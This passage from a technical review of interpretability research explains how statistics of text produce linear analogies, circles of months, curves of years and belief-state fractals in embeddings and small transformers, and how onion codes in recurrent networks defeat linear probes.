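Fournier and Dunbar tested this on text from Wikipedia and found that it failed. Only 16% of the pairs it depends on, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a five-word window. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a text large enough for all of these pairs to occur, but vectors trained on the Wikipedia text with the same window still solved analogies at the usual rate. Where the pairs did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible pairs by how well they paraphrased the first pair. The pair the analogy requires usually ranked in the millions.

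### Attributes that multiply

The ratio condition describes the statistics that produce a parallelogram, but doesn't explain why language has them. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) model a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as "royal" and "female". They assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. The ratio of how often two words appear together to how often they would by chance is then a product of one factor for each attribute.

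In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they don't, where s is the attribute's strength. With strengths of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, king and queen get 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which means they occur together 1.2 times as often as chance would suggest. The full table of ratios is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
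| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the king row by the queen row gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67. Dividing the man row by the woman row gives the same numbers because royalty cancels in both cases, so the ratio condition holds exactly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for royalty and one for gender, and each attribute gets its own direction in the embedding.

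The analogy depends on taking the logarithm. If we build embeddings from the raw ratios, the first three dimensions represent a constant, royalty and gender, and the four words form a perfect parallelogram in them. But a fourth dimension represents the product of royalty and gender, with a value of 0.32 for man and queen and −0.32 for woman and king. In that dimension, woman − man + king comes to −0.95, far from queen's 0.32, so the closest word overall is king. The PMI table has no such product term. In Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings built from logarithms solved more analogies than those built from raw ratios.

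Their model also explains a surprising earlier result: analogies still work after researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate a relation, such as king with queen and man with woman. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words, and the deletion affects only 256 of the 65,536 cells in the co-occurrence table. The gender direction also depends on the other cells, including how often "king" occurs near "actor" or "actress". When Korchinski and colleagues made such deletions in the Wikipedia data, accuracy hardly fell. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies also worked after 85% of the words were removed, so they don't require a word for every combination of attributes, which no real language has.

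This is the most convincing of the three explanations, because it derives the ratio condition and doesn't need "king" and "woman" to occur together. It is still a big simplification, because words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit a single list of attributes, and some attributes depend on others. However, Korchinski and colleagues extended the model to attributes with a third, neutral value, and the parallelograms remained.

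A parallelogram suits an attribute that adding one vector can switch on or off, but no single vector can lead from each day of the week to the next. If the same vector r did, seven steps from Monday would lead back to Monday, so 7r = 0 and r = 0, and all seven days would be the same point. Years could lie at equal steps along a line, but a list of independent yes-or-no attributes gives no reason for 1990 to be closer to 1991 than to 1950. For such values, we need to know how co-occurrence changes with the distance between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from this relationship and derives circles and curves.

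## Derivations of circles and curves from the statistics of text

Months that are closer in the calendar appear together more often in ordinary text. Karkada and colleagues prove that this pattern is enough to arrange the representations of months in a circle, and that a similar pattern arranges those of years along an open curve. They start with word embeddings, where the mathematics can be solved exactly, and then compare the result with a language model.

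### From a table of counts to coordinates

Word embeddings roughly compress the PMI table, in which two words that occur together r times as often as by chance have the entry log r. Karkada and colleagues use a close relative of this table, in which the entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For r = 1.2 this gives 0.182, the same as log 1.2 to three decimal places. For r = 8 it gives 1.56, while log 8 is 2.08. The entries stay between −2 and 2, which makes the table easier to approximate.

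An eigenvector of the table is a list with one number for each word that the table only rescales. Multiplying the table by the list returns the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training of the word2vec kind in effect finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If φₖ(i) is word i's number in the kth eigenvector and λₖ is the eigenvalue, then the kth coordinate of the word's vector is

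√|λₖ| φₖ(i).

We can therefore compute an embedding from the table without training anything. In the simplest version of the theory, if the embedding has enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors exactly equals their entry in the table. The shape the months form then depends only on the 12-by-12 block of entries for pairs of months, and PCA on the months finds the eigenvectors of this block.

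### Why the months form a circle

Suppose each entry in the month table is a function C(d) of only the gap d between the two months. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. The row for February is then the row for January shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

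To see why, number the months j from 0 to 11 and try the list cos(2πnj/12), where n is a whole number. Multiplying it by the row for month i means adding up over all the gaps d:

Σ C(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) = cos(2πni/12) × Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The left side splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels, because the month d places ahead has the same entry as the month d places behind. The sum that remains on the right doesn't depend on i, so the table only rescales the list. The same argument works for sin(2πnj/12), with the same eigenvalue.

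For n = 1, the coordinates of each month are proportional to cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which places the twelve months on a circle in steps of 30 degrees. For n = 2, the months lie on a second circle in two further dimensions and go around it twice a year, so January and July share a point. These waves follow from the symmetry for any values of C(d), which determine only the size of each circle.

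In Wikipedia, the entries fall roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Karkada and colleagues scale time so that a year has length 2, and let σ be the distance over which the entry falls by a factor of e, before adding the contributions from the years before and after. With many evenly spaced words, the amplitude for frequency n is

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)).

If σ = 1, then a₁ = √(2/10.87) ≈ 0.43 and a₂ = √(2/40.48) ≈ 0.22. The exact formula for twelve words gives 0.43 and 0.23, so the approximation is close. The first circle is about twice as wide as the second and accounts for about 60% of the variance, which is why a plot of the first two components looks clean. The third component rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

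### An open curve for the years

Historical years don't wrap around, so the first and last years have neighbours on one side only. The table therefore isn't circulant, even though the entry for two years may still depend only on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case for entries that decline exponentially with the interval. Each component is still a sine or cosine wave, but it doesn't complete a whole number of cycles, and the waves no longer come in pairs of equal size.

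With σ = 1 and the period scaled to length 2, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. Their amplitudes are 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28. The first two components together trace a horseshoe, with the earliest and latest years at its open ends. The later components bend the horseshoe out of its plane, producing the "ripples" that researchers have seen in plots of language model representations.

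PCA finds false oscillations in smooth data, and these also typically appear as a separate wave for each component, with the slower waves larger. Here the smoothness is a real property of the text, but the ripples follow from it automatically, so they aren't evidence of anything further, such as a benefit to the model. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku need a different explanation, because a position in a line isn't a word and has no row in the table.

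The waves also explain why linear probes can read the year from such a bent curve. A probe can add up waves to approximate a sloping line, as a Fourier series does, and each additional wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values on a cycle, the best probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components. For a two-dimensional map, the guaranteed improvement is slower, and halving the error can take four times as many components.

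### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. They estimated σ from the table of counts instead of fitting it to the embeddings, which makes the comparison a fair test. The predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes matched for months and years. The overall scale usually did not, because the simple theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, and about half of the eigenvalues for Wikipedia are negative.

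Some words depart from the symmetry. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them.

Similar shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. This agreement is empirical, because the proofs cover only word embeddings. There are also exceptions that the theory can't explain. In Gemma, "May" moves towards its place on the circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear that it's a month, whereas a word embedding has one vector for both the month and the verb. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

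Most of these comparisons are between plots, but Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match for the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia text and separating the two senses of "may". The gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in the table. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96 in the first four dimensions, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the month labels.

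### Deleting the months' own counts

The circle does not depend only on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues imitated the removal of every sentence containing two months by setting all the entries between months to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

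Many words besides the names of months are associated with a season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words can't reproduce the full table of word co-occurrences, so it keeps the strongest patterns, and the time of year is one of them.

Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a passage is about. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

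p(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives

p(i, j) = p(i) p(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the time between the two words' favourite times. The model therefore derives the translation symmetry that the earlier argument had to assume. The eigenvalues of the waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. Analogies survive the deletion of their own word pairs for much the same reason.

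A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues made a table with only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again setting the entries for pairs of months to zero, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. So the circle seems to reflect how seasons affect language in general, not just how often writers mention two months together.

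### Chords and stars

The twelve shifts of the months are symmetries that form a mathematical group, a set of transformations that we can combine and undo. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from these shifts to any finite group, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. They assume that applying the same transformation to two words never changes their entry in the table.

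The group's irreducible representations then replace the waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one transformation after the other. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller representations. Storan and colleagues prove that the words' coordinates are entries of these matrices. For the shifts of the months, the matrices are single complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are the cosines and sines from before.

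In their musical example, Storan and colleagues treated the 24 major and minor three-note chords in 371 Bach chorales as "words". The transformations are transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which turns the scale upside down and exchanges major and minor chords. Averaging all the entries that should be equal under this symmetry reduced 300 independent numbers to 19, which still accounted for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

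The theory predicts that the major chords form one ring and the minor chords another, in the same plane. In the largest such plane, each semitone corresponds to a turn of 150 degrees. G is seven semitones above C, which makes a turn of 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. So G lies next to C, while C sharp is almost opposite. This order is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe how closely keys are related. The predicted and actual positions in this plane had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

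If the chords have the symmetry, the rings in their embeddings follow mathematically, so a network trained differently is a more informative test. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the match was 0.91. However, Storan and colleagues picked the layer where the structure was strong and took the prediction's free parameters from the model's activations. The result supports the symmetry but doesn't show that Bach's chord counts predict the model's activations.

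The other example is the night sky, where Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 give an ordinary sphere. The theory also predicts dimensions for the five harmonics of degree 2, the seven of degree 3 and so on, just as the months have smaller circles besides the main one.

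In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four principal components were mostly of degree 1, and the next four were mostly of degree 2. One of the first four largely separated stars from constellations, which explains why there were four rather than three. Five of the seven models showed the same order. The degree-1 part matched the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

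The link to text is weaker here. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and found four in which co-occurrence followed position in the sky. Embeddings from those four books matched the true positions at 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects, but the match is less surprising because the books were selected for this pattern. A general sample of Wikipedia text 130 times as long showed no such pattern. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text as in the four books would produce a match as good as Mistral's. This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has measured these statistics in Mistral's training text.

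### Correlated features under compression

Prieto and colleagues reached the months' ring from a different starting point, the theory of superposition. Their network has to rebuild its list of words from the compressed version. If word i has the direction wᵢ and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't, the network rebuilds fᵢ as

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference. The usual account treats it as noise. The network should keep the directions close to perpendicular, or point them in opposite directions, and use a negative bᵢ to remove what is left. This works well if features are rare and independent of each other.

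Words in real text aren't independent. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the two have similar directions, the interference from "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas". If a passage lists all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, so they don't falsely switch on "Christmas". The network relies heavily on this interference to rebuild some words. It could hardly rebuild "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but did much better in 81% of the real passages that contained it. In passages about similar subjects that didn't mention the Beatles, the ReLU and the negative constant still kept the network from falsely switching on "Beatles".

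The network relies more on correlations when it has fewer dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained it on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, as in the usual account, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Penalising large weights during training also makes the network more likely to use correlations. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total squared weight is about 1,000 if the network uses the correlations and about 10,000 if it filters out interference.

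In Karkada and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the circle remains even when there are plenty of dimensions. A word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrence table itself, whereas Prieto and colleagues' network has to reproduce the passage and uses correlations only to save space. A language model predicts the next token instead, so we can't infer from either result how large a model would have to be before its representations of the months stopped forming a circle.

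Value-coding, where the task itself requires a quantity, doesn't depend on correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say whether one American city lies north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west of another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to learn, yet the network's embeddings contained a map. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was still 93% when the researchers kept only the two coordinates in its embeddings, but fell to 22%, no better than guessing, when they removed only those coordinates.

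### Distances along the curve

A curve representing years can keep them in the right order but still stretch some decades and compress others. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a condition under which distances along the curve are meaningful. It defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance d between any two of them. For calendar dates, d could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year.

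They assume that each value has its own direction, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function of d². For small distances, this means that the similarity is about 1 − kd² for some constant k. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here comes to 2kd². A small step d in the concept therefore has length √(2k) d in the model. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

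length of a path on the manifold = √(2k) × length of the matching path in the concept.

The shortest path along the manifold then corresponds to the shortest path between the two values. On a flat ring of radius 1, for example, the similarity is cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so k = ½ and the two paths have the same length. The theorem doesn't apply to a straight line across the middle of the ring, because that line leaves the manifold.

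Modell and colleagues tested this on a text-embedding model from OpenAI and on GPT-2. For dates, path lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. The evidence for colours was weaker. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart, so the number of years between two points did not reliably predict their distance on the curve. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. They chose the scale after the first one had failed, so its good fit is weaker evidence than the result for dates.

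The stretching also conflicts with translation symmetry, which would make any two years a decade apart equally distant. The symmetry may hold only roughly, and GPT-2 learned from different text than the Wikipedia embeddings.

The two theories also differ mathematically. In Karkada and colleagues' exponential model, similarity between nearby years falls in proportion to the gap d between them, not d². If we halve the spacing between values, each step shrinks only by a factor of √2, so the path's length grows without limit as we add more values. This matters little for evenly spaced years, because all the steps are equally long. The problem also disappears if we keep only the first few waves, because their sum is smooth.

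### The functions that a shape makes readable

Each part of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of an activation's entries, so a feature's shape determines what the next part can easily compute from it. If the months lie on a flat ring, any weighted sum of the two coordinates is a wave with one peak a year. Such a sum can separate summer from winter, but it can't be high in both spring and autumn unless it also includes coordinates from the months' second circle. Modell and colleagues describe the same effect for a quantity z between 0 and 1, where a weighted sum of the coordinates of a curve that include z, z² and z³ can produce any cubic polynomial in z.

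*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen et al., 2026) proves in general that the geometry of the embedding fully determines which functions are linearly readable. It studies feature fields, which are features whose value is itself a function over some space, such as a belief about an object's location that gives a probability to every position on a map. An ordinary linear probe finds one point in activation space to read out one number, while the paper's linear field probe finds a point for every position. The paper also reports evidence of feature fields in transformers.

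The relation also works in reverse, so researchers can recover a shape from the functions they are able to read. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that the contributions of different features add up and that the feature of interest is independent of the rest of the input. The manifold is then

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + f₃(z)u₃ + …,

where the f's are the functions of z that a linear probe can predict best and the u's are fixed directions. Modell's method finds the functions first and then the directions. He applied it to Llama 2-7b, an open language model, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The functions it found could approximately separate each decade from the others.

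A function that can be read from a model's representations isn't necessarily one that the model uses. Word embeddings, for example, contain the circle of months, although they are only a table of vectors with no later layers to use it. The derivations explain why a circle should appear in any system that learns these statistics, whether or not the system uses it, so its presence is weaker evidence of use. Modell therefore tested for use separately by moving Llama's activations along the fitted curve, and found that the release years in the model's answers changed accordingly.

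## Small networks trained on known processes: belief states and codes that defeat linear readout

No one knows the exact process that generates a language model's training text, so derivations of the model's geometry have to rely on estimates such as word counts from Wikipedia. With a small network, a researcher can instead write a short program that generates the training sequences, and work out in advance what an ideal predictor of them would need to track. Such experiments uncovered the clock algorithm, which small transformers use to add numbers that wrap around like hours. They have also found an intricate shape that a linear map can read, and a code that requires a nonlinear one.

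### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process has several hidden states. At each step, it randomly emits a token and either stays in its current state or moves to another. The probabilities depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With their settings, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

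An observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. It contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. If η is the belief and the next token is x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where the entry of the matrix Tₓ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x.

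Suppose the observer starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The next symbol is B. The process may have changed state in between, so the probability of state 1 first falls to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and the other two rise to 0.11375 each. Multiplying these by the probability of a B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Their sum, about 0.163, is the probability of seeing a B at this point. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). After one B, state 2 is the most likely, but state 1 is still a serious possibility.

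Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. Seeing an A moves every possible belief into a smaller triangle near the first corner, with corners at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C do the same near the other two corners. After two tokens the belief must lie in one of nine still smaller triangles, and after three tokens in one of 27. Repeating this forever produces a fractal, a pattern made of distorted smaller copies of itself.

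### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through it, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal in fine detail. Its mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

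A linear map can put seven weekday centroids in almost any arrangement. The map fitted by Shai and colleagues had much less freedom, because it had to place the activations from 59,049 ten-token sequences using only 195 parameters. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best-fitting map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the unshuffled data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design.

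Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula relates B to state 2 and C to state 3. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the belief states, at a smaller scale, so a network that represented only next-token probabilities could still contain the fractal.

For this reason the second experiment is more informative. Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on groups of three bits, in which the first two bits are random and the third is 1 only if they differ. Whether the first bit of a group is 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be either. But the two cases have different belief states, because the third bit will equal the second if the first was 0 and differ from it if the first was 1. An observer also has to infer where the groups begin, which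 brings the number of belief states to 36. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between the next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

No single layer contained this geometry. Shai and colleagues found it only after they concatenated the activations from all the layers into one vector.

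Training a recurrent network only to predict the next token can still preserve information about later ones, because the network carries only its state from one token to the next and can't recover any distinction it drops. Keenan Pepper found belief geometry in such networks. The argument is weaker for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. The representation also doesn't have to be linear. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without a linear belief geometry. The linear fit is therefore an empirical finding about training that no theorem guarantees. Shai and colleagues also made no interventions, so they could not tell whether the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

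### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before it, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. At each position, an attention head can only add a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with nonnegative weights. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what a single layer can do within these limits and compares the result with small transformers trained on Mess3.

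Their approximation starts from the belief an observer would have without any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction for a token n steps back shrinks by a factor of (1 − 3x)ⁿ, because old tokens reveal less about the current state. In one experiment x was 0.15, and each state emitted its favoured token with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the approximation is

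(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + 0.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) + (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133) = (0.347, 0.527, 0.127),

while Bayes' rule gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

Over all possible sequences, these sums form a second, clearly different fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found it in the residual stream just after attention. The MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, then transformed it into the correct belief geometry. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

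The theory also predicts that one attention head isn't enough when x is above 1/3. In that case, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections have to alternate between positive and negative as the distance grows. A single head can't produce this alternation because its attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did predict worse on such data, and their belief geometry was incomplete. With two heads, which pushed the belief in opposite directions, the networks reached the solution that the theory predicted.

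This account is much more detailed than a linear probe can give, because it explains both the final shape and the odd one that precedes it. But the theory covers only the first layer, and the match was good when the favoured token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and got gradually worse outside that range. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) has since extended the Mess3 experiment to study how the mechanism changes with scale.

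### Several processes at once

Beliefs about a complicated world soon become too large to store. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a belief that assigns a probability to each combination needs 242 numbers (the last one follows, since the probabilities add up to 1). But if the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so two numbers for each process are enough, or ten in total.

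Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which version a transformer learns. They ran five such processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data showed that a token had five parts. They expected separate beliefs to take up 10 dimensions and a joint belief to take up 135. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the prediction for separate beliefs. Their main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

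Each process had roughly its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others. This matches the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, except that all five features are active on every input, so the sum isn't sparse. A sparse autoencoder is therefore a poor fit for such a network.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and ten numbers are no longer enough for the best predictions. The transformers' representations still settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but slowly gained dimensions when there was more. A neat low-dimensional shape may therefore reflect how transformers learn as well as the structure of the data.

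Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the theory to agents that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that beliefs about such agents remain separate if the beliefs start uncorrelated and the observer sees all the agents' outputs. In a transformer trained on two interacting agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. When up to five agents passed messages around a circle, the number of dimensions used grew in proportion to the number of agents, while a joint belief would have needed up to eleven times as many dimensions.

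They also intervened on the activations, which the 2024 experiments had not done. They replaced the part of an activation that represented the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's old prediction and the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, so the points in between are meaningful too. This is strong evidence that the network uses the shape to compute its predictions, although the method did not work well for every process they tried.

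The separation breaks down if part of the interaction is hidden. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's outputs from the data, the exact beliefs needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the dimensionality of the transformers' activations rose from an average of 16 to 27. Ordinary text leaves out much of what produced it, so language models may not divide their beliefs as cleanly as these small networks do. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) report belief geometry in language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes the evidence from Gemma-2-9B as preliminary.

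### Onion codes

In all these experiments, a linear map could recover the beliefs. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and found a code that a linear map could not decode. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. Gates control how much of each new token enters the state. After the last token, this vector has to contain the entire sequence. The network then outputs the tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input.

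The smallest networks gave each token a single direction and marked its position by size. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In their toy version, each token enters the state at 0.4 times the size of the one before, so the sequence C, A, B becomes

1 × C + 0.4 × A + 0.16 × B,

where the letters stand for the tokens' vectors. The output layer picks the largest component, which is C. The network gets C back as input and subtracts it, which leaves A as the largest, and then B. Repeated tokens cause no trouble. The sequence A, B, A becomes 1.16 × A + 0.4 × B, and removing the first A leaves 0.16 × A + 0.4 × B, so B comes next. The factor has to be below 0.5, because otherwise the later tokens together could outweigh the current one. With 0.4, their sizes add up to at most 0.67.

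No linear probe can read the second token from this state. The component along A is 1 if A came first, 0.4 if it came second and 0.16 if it came third. A linear function rises or falls steadily along any direction, so it can't be highest at the middle value, 0.4. Subtracting the first token would help, but that requires identifying it, which is a nonlinear step.

The onion code saves space, since it needs only 30 distinguishable directions for 30 tokens in nine positions, while a linear code needs 270. Judging by their gates, large and small networks also seemed to work differently. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered at a smaller size. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates closed sharply and at different times, which gave each position its own dimensions.

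To test this, Csordás and colleagues edited the final state and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the intended change. One linear method searched for a separate subspace for each position and copied its contents from another sequence. Another searched for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion edit, they instead learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position j, and changed the state h to

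h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old).

The percentage of successful edits depended heavily on the size of the network:

| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Both linear methods failed on the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly. The onion edit mostly succeeded, but its success rate fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the main scaling terms instead of learning them.

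A search for subspaces might fail only because the search is too weak. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training networks that did not receive their own outputs, so they could not remove one token at a time. Networks with 64 dimensions then learned a linear code, and the search for pairs succeeded 95% of the time. A linear probe reached 89% accuracy on these networks and 1% on the onion networks of the same size. A small neural network used as a probe reached only 4% on the onion code, but a probe that removed the tokens in order reached 97%.

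### Magnitude codes in transformers

Onion codes may be limited to small recurrent networks. The larger GRUs had linear codes, and an onion code is useful only if the network must retrieve its tokens in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues tested no transformers, but they argue that large language models face similar pressure to save space because they also have many more features than dimensions.

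*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions through a linear map, and the final step from the residual stream to the output scores is also linear. The paper argues that any feature that passes through these steps must occupy a linear subspace. But a linear output layer alone does not prevent an onion code, because the GRU also has a linear output layer. The GRU relies on feeding its outputs back in as inputs, and language models do the same whenever they generate text.

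*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines attention heads that pass on information about a token's position. In these heads, position followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The correlation between position and the size of the vector a head adds to the residual stream was at most 0.31 in either direction, which is good evidence against a magnitude code for position in those heads. Whether a transformer ever stores several tokens in the same subspace at different sizes remains an open question.

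### When any algorithm fits any network

Csordás and colleagues found the onion code only by looking beyond linear maps, but researchers can find almost anything if the map is too flexible. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers often look for a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They then patch a variable's value from one input into the run on another and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The search for subspaces in the GRUs was a test of this kind, restricted to linear maps.

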